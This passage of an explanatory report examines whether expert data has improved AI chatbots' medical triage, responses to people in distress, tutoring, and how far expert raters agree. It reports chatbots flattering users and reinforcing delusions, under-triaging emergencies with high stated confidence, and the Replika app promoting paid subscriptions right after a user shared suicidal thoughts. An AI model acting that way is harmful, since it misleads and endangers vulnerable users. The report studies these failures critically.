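| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
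| Overall under-triage | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

This time, the models looked safer when they were forced to answer by choosing a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation generally improves triage. Across all 60 messages, the answer format made less difference, with accuracy between 79% and 84%. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same messages.

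The 50% figure probably exaggerates the danger. Every answer the judges marked as not urgent enough received a C, which means the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the answers to the ketoacidosis case typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges put this advice in the same category as waiting until tomorrow.

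About 60% of all prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. To score such answers fairly, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before the test records its final recommendation. This would also test whether the model asks the right questions, a skill that matters in practice and may make it safer than a model that guesses the right letter.

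### What remains of the Mount Sinai findings

The replication shows that the measured rate of under-triage depends heavily on the format. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so the replication doesn't show that it would have done better in a different format. They also acknowledge that changing the format may alter the advice itself as well as its score.

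With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged 17% of emergencies, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Mount Sinai's 52% covers all 16 variations of each message and the replication used only one. On that variation, ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergencies wrong, but four answers are far too few to show whether it was better or worse than the other models.

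In the earlier experiment, the researchers did run all 16 variations of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 of 16 conversations about asthma and 9 of 16 about ketoacidosis, and was especially inconsistent when someone had played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's concern about comments that play down symptoms applies to at least one other advanced model, and to clear emergencies as well as borderline cases.

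The models also had trouble with the symptoms-only asthma case in every format of the larger experiment. They usually advised the patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. Mount Sinai's physicians had decided he should go to the emergency department at once, but the clinician who checked the answers for the replication considered same-day care appropriate. The size of the failure therefore depends partly on which physicians set the standard. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the crisis banner, so their results do not affect the finding about it.

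The researchers also tried adding an instruction for each model to reason like a frontline clinician, and to consider separately how serious a problem might be and how soon someone needed to see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90%, compared with 74% to 87% in the other four formats. This was a single run, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it suggests that a developer can improve a product's triage by changing its instructions, with no new training data. So when a health chatbot improves, outsiders can't assume that physicians' ratings were responsible.

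### Later triage tests

A later test gives some indication of how a newer model answers questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares 150 responses from each of three models. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than was needed in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%).

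The two studies used different cases, so the gap between this 8% and Mount Sinai's 52% doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the earlier errors. The 8% also comes from only 50 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. To measure progress directly, researchers would have to give the original asthma messages to the current version of ChatGPT Health. Both studies tested finished products rather than the effect of expert data.

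Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify the remaining errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots chose from four levels of urgency and rated their confidence. They underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. The confidence ratings did little to distinguish these errors from correct answers, since 96% of all confidence ratings were high.

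### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a second health benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers clinicians' questions about patient care, documentation and medical research. According to the paper's abstract, physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on each rubric. OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its current models.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physicians' answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The same model scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT set up for medical work. That is almost 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 scored without the setup, while the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 was only 1.9. The Decoder questions how much of the gain comes from the setup and how much from the design of the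 benchmark, whose conversations physicians wrote using ChatGPT for Clinicians.

OpenAI also reported a much higher figure for the same product. Before its release, physicians rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 test conversations as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The two results are compatible, because an answer can be safe and accurate but still fail many of a rubric's criteria on a hard case. A claim about reliability therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions and the standard for passing.

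*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, includes newer models. It ran each of the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional eight times and adjusted the scores for length, so that models could not score higher just by writing more. The published tables divide the cases into five kinds of clinical work. A model's overall score can't be lower than its score on its worst kind of work, so the results can be roughly compared with April's.

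| Developer | Score in April 2026 | Lowest possible overall score of a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 48.1 | GPT-6 Astra: 61.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 47.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 43.8 | Gemini 4 Argon: 53.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 36.1 | Grok 4.7: 52.2 |

All four developers improved by at least 10 points, and xAI by at least 16. The two sets of tests may have used different settings, so small differences between these gains mean little. But OpenAI's network of physicians can't be the main reason its competitors improved. They may have used their own medical experts, or their models may have become better at reasoning in general.

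Average scores hide large differences between subjects. Among the ten models that ranked highest in *InclusionMed*, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 48.8 for safety and ethics, where individual models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Some of the low scores may not reflect bad advice, because the researchers counted a case as a failure if a provider's safety filter blocked the question and repeated attempts failed. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, graded all the answers, which might have favoured OpenAI's other models.

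Most of the ten models did worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. The median model earned 66% of the available weight on these criteria, compared with 80% for adapting advice to the setting and available resources. Mount Sinai's prompt prevented ChatGPT Health from asking for more information, but these results suggest that models allowed to ask would often not ask the right questions.

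HealthBench Professional tests answers given to clinicians, who can recognise some mistakes before they reach a patient. *InclusionMed* includes no benchmark designed mainly for patients or the public. It tried the original HealthBench but left it out because eight quite different models scored too close together to separate reliably.

### From answers to care

Even a correct answer helps only if the patient describes the problem well enough and acts on the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct. San Francisco hospital physician Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that real triage will be the decisive test for health chatbots, and that human clinicians still do better at it.

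In actual care, patients do not always act on the advice of AI triage tools. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere, and others may not have needed it. But if only 47% of people with a real emergency followed advice to go to hospital, improving a chatbot from 90% to 95% correct would raise the share who arrive from about 42% to 45%. More persuasive wording could do more good than the extra accuracy, and physicians might be able to help with that too.

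The studies in the review found under-triage in 2% to 17% of assessments. The lowest figure may partly reflect a stricter definition, which counted only errors likely to cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by an AI tool. In one study, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found none in which the advice had compromised the patient's safety.

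These results are reassuring, but they come from a mix of triage tools, at least one of which was used during the COVID-19 surge, before ChatGPT existed. They don't measure the effect of physicians' training data on a modern chatbot. The studies were also too small to rule out rare harm. The largest sample behind these under-triage rates had 877 assessments. If an AI tool seriously harmed one patient in 290, a study of that size would still have about a 5% chance of including no cases. Among ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users, even one serious harm per 100,000 people would mean 2,300 a week.

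## Has expert data made models respond better to people in distress and to learners?

Clinical guidelines often specify how urgently a patient needs care, so researchers can mark a triage answer right or wrong. They are less useful for deciding how to answer a frightened man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. OpenAI drew heavily on mental health clinicians for a GPT-5 update on 3 October 2025 that was intended to improve how ChatGPT handles such conversations.

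### What the clinicians did

OpenAI admitted two weaknesses in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). Its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so it might recommend a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. It could also miss a danger when the user described it cheerfully. In OpenAI's example, a person who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have explored the idea with him and reinforced it.

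More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners worked on the update, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, and advised on the general approach, though not every clinician did all of these. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls *taxonomies*, describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to respond. It had outside experts review its definitions, then used the guides to train the model and measure its behaviour.

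The work covered three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania; suicide and self-harm; and *emotional reliance*, an attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to the man who fears the aircraft, ChatGPT takes his fear seriously but tells him that nothing in the sky can steal his thoughts. It also suggests ways to calm down and people he could contact. Agreeing with him might have felt kinder, but it would have strengthened the belief that frightened him.

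OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so these percentages would amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

### Three sets of results

OpenAI evaluated the update in three ways. Clinicians compared the updated model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model. Language models graded the updated model and the August version of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations. OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT's responses fell short in real use.

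| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable responses, August to October | Live traffic: fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

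The middle column counts good responses and the others count bad ones. As reductions in bad responses, the automated results are 89%, 61% and 94%. They still can't be compared directly with the clinicians' figures, because the clinicians used an older model, GPT-4o, as the baseline. OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor responses, the August model would have given fewer than 75, and the October model would have given 61, based on the clinicians' 39% reduction from GPT-4o. The update itself would then have cut poor responses by less than 19%. This calculation is rough, since the two percentages may come from different tests, but it suggests that some of the 39% reduction predates the update.

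The choice of test cases also matters. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new automated tests for mental health and emotional reliance used cases that existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults are gone, but it can miss new ones. The scores therefore don't mean that the newer model responds well to 92% of people with severe symptoms or that the August model failed 73% of them.

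The automated tests also used the same definition of a good response that had guided the training. The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence that the responses improved, even though two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The raters came from the group that helped with the update, and some may also have written ideal answers for it, although OpenAI describes them as independent.

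The live-traffic estimates come closest to what users experienced, but they are the hardest to attribute to training. OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If one model responded badly in 10% of sensitive conversations and another in 4%, moving all such conversations from the first to the second would cut bad responses by 60% without changing either model. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, which may have changed how people used ChatGPT. For suicide and self-harm, it credits the 65% fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model".

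Rare conversations are also hard to count. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of all other messages would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. A small change in the detector, or in what people write about, could therefore change the estimate even if ChatGPT responded to people in distress as before.

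None of the three measurements isolates the clinicians' contribution. The October update evidently also changed behaviour that had little to do with mental health. The model's score for avoiding exploitative sexual content rose from 78.5% to 91.0%, while its accuracy on short factual questions slipped from 46% to 44%. OpenAI again published no ablation.

### Did outside researchers see the same improvement?

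The best independent evidence that GPT-5 changed comes from an unplanned comparison. In August 2025 the researcher Sam Paech tested it with SpiralBench, in which another language model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns. Researchers at Princeton repeated 14 of his conversations in early October. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one in August, but that helpful behaviour was well ahead by October.

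The researchers ran both tests through the API, which software developers use to access models, and requested the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's update may well have caused the reversal, though the researchers did not test that explanation. GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so a change in the testing method is unlikely to be the cause. Comparing GPT-5's results between the two months gives better evidence of the update's effect than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which is a separate model.

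Most people use ChatGPT through its website or app, so student assistants also pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand. They rated the strength of each good or bad behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total score per turn across 14 conversations in each setting.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
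| Flattery | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All helpful behaviour | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 showed about 70% less harmful behaviour than GPT-4o. The increase in helpful behaviour was too small to distinguish from chance with so few conversations. GPT-4o looked far worse through the API than in ChatGPT, so API test results may not apply to the product people use. The graders were students, not clinicians, and often disagreed about individual turns, but the main results were the same whichever grader's ratings the researchers used.

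Later models don't give a consistent picture. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cites simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions than GPT-4o. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses more often than GPT-5 did:

| Subject of the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
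| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

These prompts tested whether a model would supply content that could enable harm, so a model could get better at challenging delusions and worse on this test. The paper's main comparison is with Ash, a mental health chatbot that did much better than all three. A replication by other researchers would make the result more convincing. If the result holds up, an improvement in one version does not reliably carry over to the next, even though OpenAI had expanded its standard safety tests before releasing GPT-5.1.

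### Do the gains last through long conversations?

Most published tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal people use a single message and a single reply, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. These tests can't detect whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a problem OpenAI described in August 2025.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often in ChatGPT, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is an improvement for a user whose delusion is getting worse, but an average over the whole conversation would hide it.

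Real conversations can be much longer than 20 turns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average works out at 82, so a minority must have been extremely long. Only 11.8% of the chats were with GPT-5, too few to compare it with GPT-4o, but in some of them GPT-5 still flattered users and went along with delusions. The logs can't show how common this was among all users, since they come from people who had already run into trouble.

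OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. The second figure must come from a different test, because a score above 95% can't rise by half. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

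OpenAI's 2026 work also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation into later ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when ChatGPT should create a summary, how much earlier context might matter, and how long the model should take it into account. In tests across several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Because the clinicians partly shaped the product's design, even a perfect study of their training data would miss some of the effect of their expertise.

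### Recognising danger and asking about it

Two clinician-designed tests suggest that chatbots now seldom overlook a suicidal user, but often fail to find out how much danger the person is in. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes the first test, VERA-MH. Language models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and all the raters worked for Spring Health, a mental health care company.

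The clinicians failed a chatbot for missing the risk altogether in only 4 of 270 ratings. In 144 (53%), they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. These figures combine all three models, so they don't show whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

The second test, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), is newer and much larger. It used 200 simulated patients to test 33 models from 14 providers, many of them with several settings. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and a patient might reveal them only gradually over 20 turns. A panel that included clinicians and former patients wrote the grading criteria. GPT-4o applied the criteria and matched the clinicians' agreed verdict on 94.2% of items. Pairs of clinicians agreed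 on 89.4%, though this comparison favours the judge model, as it did in the study of empathy by Kumar and colleagues.

The average score for recognising and interpreting risk was 99.8 out of 100, so this part of the test hardly distinguishes between models. The average for exploring the risk was 79.9, with individual results from 22.1 to 93.1. Weaker models left out essential questions, such as those about immediate danger or what might keep the patient safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the two risk measures combined, 96.11.

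The leading models' results are impressive, but they confirm OpenAI's reported gains only indirectly. Vowels and colleagues did not set out to compare GPT-5 before and after the October update, and they tested models through the API, without the safeguards of a finished product. They kept the test conversations private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. One of the two lead authors works for Kivira Health, a British company.

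### Teaching

In education too, an expert may approve of a tutor's messages even though the student learns little from them. In 2024, Google used educators' judgements to train LearnLM, a model for teaching. Educators can judge whether the model asks a helpful question or gives away the answer too soon, but students have to be tested to find out whether this helps them learn.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in May and June 2025. On the learning platform Eedi, the researchers randomly assigned students to either pre-written hints or one-to-one tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the system randomly connected the student with either an expert human tutor or LearnLM, an AI model supervised by a human tutor. The researchers asked whether LearnLM's teaching was sound and, separately, whether students learned more.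 They concluded that AI tutoring can support students safely and effectively, though they call the trial exploratory.

The supervision protected students, but it also means the trial can't show how they would do with LearnLM alone. If a tutor catches a mistake before it does any harm, the student's progress reflects the tutor's skill as well as the model's.

Random assignment by session also makes lasting effects hard to measure, because the same student might have a human tutor on Monday and LearnLM on Thursday. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports an American trial with a similar problem. Researchers randomly divided 900 human tutors into two groups and gave one group help from an AI system. Students got whichever tutor was available, so they could switch groups between sessions. The researchers could compare sessions, but a student's progress over a term might owe something to tutors from both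 groups.

The British trial also can't show how much the educators' data contributed to learning, because it had no group taught by an ordinary model under the same supervision. Students might have learned just as much from such a model. In that case, the educators' judgements would have made LearnLM's messages more acceptable to teachers but no more useful to students.

### Sounding caring and helping

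Approval and benefit can differ more in mental health, because a warm tone is easy to produce and easy to mistake for help. In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots statements that therapists would treat as emergencies. Clinicians checked whether each reply named the danger, expressed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource such as a phone number, and invited the person to keep talking.

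ChatGPT, then running GPT-4.1, expressed empathy in every reply but came second to last overall. It never invited the person to continue. When a user announced a plan to "end the pain", ChatGPT said it was sorry and urged the user to talk to someone, but gave no number to call. The model predates the October 2025 update, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT now. But it shows why a developer shouldn't use empathy as a measure of safety.

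A chatbot can also follow a safety rule in a way that leaves the person feeling rejected. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated, which is the opposite of recommended clinical practice. The user may feel dismissed when more questions could show how urgent the danger is.

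Too much comfort can also cause harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated user with psychosis who repeatedly asks to be told he is safe but avoids anything that might contradict his fears. Each reassuring reply may calm him briefly but make the delusion more stable. Clinicians who rate one reply at a time could approve every reply and miss the harm done by the whole conversation.

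Vowels and colleagues instructed models to be warmer, to listen before making suggestions, and to ask brief, focused questions. This raised the average score for handling risk by only 0.11 points, and scores fell in 37 of 61 comparisons. The instructions did not include asking about danger unprompted, which may be why most models did no better at handling risk.

A company's commercial aims can also undo the effect of a caring tone, a problem that better-written replies from therapists would not fix. Evaluators in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* found the companion app Replika natural, friendly and apparently empathetic, but it also recommended paid subscriptions, including immediately after a user shared suicidal thoughts.

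In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to seek help, then claimed to have called a crisis line, to be in an ambulance, and to have reached the hospital, all while still typing. GPT-5's replies were encouraging throughout. The model had no way to check whether any of this was true, and a grader reading a real conversation wouldn't either.

To find out whether clinicians' data helps people in distress, researchers would have to track how those people fare as well as evaluate the chatbot's replies. They could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a chatbot, one trained with the clinicians' data and one without, then record who contacted a friend or a support service and how they were doing some weeks later. Such a trial would be harder to run than one in a classroom because staff would have to be ready to step in when a participant was in danger,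 and their help would make any difference between the two versions' effects harder to detect.

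## What should a model learn when experts disagree?

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability. How good it is depends on the share of answers the clinicians approved of, which OpenAI did not publish.

Two clinicians who approve of most answers will often agree by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

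kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers, the middle of OpenAI's range, and each approves of 80%. By chance, they would both approve of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.19.

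| Answers each clinician approves of | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians judged that HealthBench answers met the criteria 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.36.

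Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. Suppose that two lawyers each approve of 95% of answers and agree on 92%. Kappa is only 0.16, because they would agree on more than 90% by chance. *LP-Eval* (2026) calls this the *prevalence paradox*. Its legal experts gave most of a set of machine-written legal propositions the top mark, and their agreement was 0.96 on another measure, Gwet's AC1. The two lawyers would score 0.91 on that measure.

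Both figures are correct. The lawyers rarely disagree, but when one of them rejects an answer, the other accepts it four times out of five. Their ratings are good evidence that most of the answers are acceptable, but they are poor data for teaching a model what to avoid, because the lawyers rarely reject the same answer. If developers published how many answers both raters accepted, both rejected, or disagreed on, readers could calculate either measure.

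### Psychiatrists, physicians and lawyers

Some of the lowest agreement comes from psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings, they independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 for how clearly an answer stated an AI's limits to 0.30 for active listening. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

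The psychiatrists differed most over answers about hallucinations and suicide and least over ADHD, although the average gap between these subjects was only about 0.14 of a point. In interviews, they explained what they were looking for:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient with answers that were safe but not very helpful.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would go on to seek help. In this view, a safe answer fails if it is so cold that the person closes the chat.
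- Psychiatrist C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 because hardly any met C's standard for stating an AI's limits. A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to provide therapy. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2, which is too regular a difference for carelessness to explain.

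The evidence on harm is less clear because the paper states in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale, and in another that a higher harm score means more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so C considered the answers either the safest or the most dangerous, depending on which statement is right.

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely. In the VERA-MH test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that all three raters gave the same verdict in 74.7% of 450 ratings, so any two of them agreed about 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters, was 0.77. In an earlier round, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had found clinicians' ratings inconsistent and concluded that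 the clinicians needed more structured training.

Training and a more detailed form may well have improved agreement, but the conversations and the rubric had changed too. The later raters also all worked at the company that developed the test, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches.

How much lawyers agree varies greatly with the question. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two lawyers who marked models' answers to Greek bar exam questions reached an alpha of 0.74. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), people with legal training judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act, and alpha was 0.65. Alpha was just 0.10 in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged whether a simplified legal text kept its legal meaning. Two of the annotators regularly disagreed with the other three.

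Some of this disagreement may just be a difference in strictness. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts gave 50 law exam answers marks out of 10. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70, which ignores whether one expert marks lower than another, but a weighted kappa of 0.49, which falls when they differ in this way. A strict lawyer and a lenient one may still prefer the same one of two answers, so a developer can avoid part of the problem by collecting comparisons instead of marks.

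### Four reasons for disagreement

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that since losing his job he has often thought he would be better off dead. The chatbot replies with sympathy, asks whether he is safe tonight and suggests that he call his doctor. Three psychiatrists approve of the reply and a fourth rejects it. There are several possible reasons:

- *Error.* The fourth psychiatrist was tired and overlooked the question about safety.
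- *Vague guidelines.* The rubric requires "crisis resources", and the psychiatrists disagree about whether a family doctor counts.
- *Missing context.* The message doesn't give the man's age. The fourth psychiatrist, who treats adolescents, pictured a boy of 16.
- *Professional judgement.* The fourth psychiatrist believes that a chatbot should give a hotline number as soon as anyone mentions such thoughts. The others believe that a number given too early can end the conversation.

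The data would show one rejection and three approvals in every case. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and recording disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. To follow this advice, a developer first has to find out why the experts disagree.

Having experts grade the same answers again some weeks later would show how much of their disagreement is error or inconsistency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how consistent the physicians were.

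HealthBench found that graders disagreed more often when a conversation was missing context. Physicians had separately labelled the conversations that lacked information or were ambiguously worded. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases from those conversations, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

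The paper emphasises that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They are poor at predicting which cases will split graders, because graders still agreed on most cases that lacked information. Still, if graders had split on only 13.2% of those cases too, the overall disagreement rate in this sample would have fallen from about 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic because the conversations may have differed in other ways.

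How strict each physician was overall had very little effect on disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. This looks very different from the result for the three psychiatrists, but yes-or-no criteria leave less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale does. A physician who is strict about some cases and lenient about others would also have little effect on the 2.4% figure.

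### Can experts put their standards into words?

A possible remedy for vague guidelines is to ask experts to write down how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help a model reproduce experts' scores. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They judged six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness, then completed a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on several examples.

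The researchers tried three ways to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, predict each expert's scores. They put examples of the expert's scores in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on a small number of them, or used *model editing*, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters and was developed mainly for correcting facts. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the score exactly.

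Editing raised the share of exact matches from 17.9% to 27.9% and reduced the share of predictions that were wrong by two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%. The averages in the table differ a little from these figures, probably because they give every expert equal weight.

| Method | Average exact matches | Lowest and highest expert |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.1% | 2.3% and 33.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.1% | 10.9% and 43.5% |
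| Model editing, using the expert's background | 29.4% | 20.3% and 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 33.3% | 21.5% and 45.9% |

When the researchers added the experts' stated criteria to the editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two points for another. The largest fall was from 31.7% to 18.3%, and the smallest was 0.8 points, which may be due to chance. When the researchers also added the experts' reasoning, accuracy was still lower for seven of the nine than with background information alone.

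Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot fully express. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say how she knows. If expert judgement works like this, a rubric will always leave some of it out.

The experiment is only weak evidence for that explanation. The experts described their criteria after they finished scoring, so they may have given reasons they worked out afterward. Model editing may also be a poor way to teach a model several paragraphs of criteria, and a larger model might follow them better if they were in its prompt. Written standards have worked elsewhere. GPT-5.1 produced good medical rubrics by applying the 119 principles that physicians helped write for *ClinAlign*. Lin and colleagues also caution that they studied few experts, one task, one model and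 one editing method.

The model was much better at predicting some qualities than others. Across the editing experiments, it matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guesses on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time, so the model's innovativeness scores must have been consistently too high or too low. Lin and colleagues suggest that some qualities are harder to predict because they require outside knowledge or value judgements, but a bias in the model could explain part of the difficulty.

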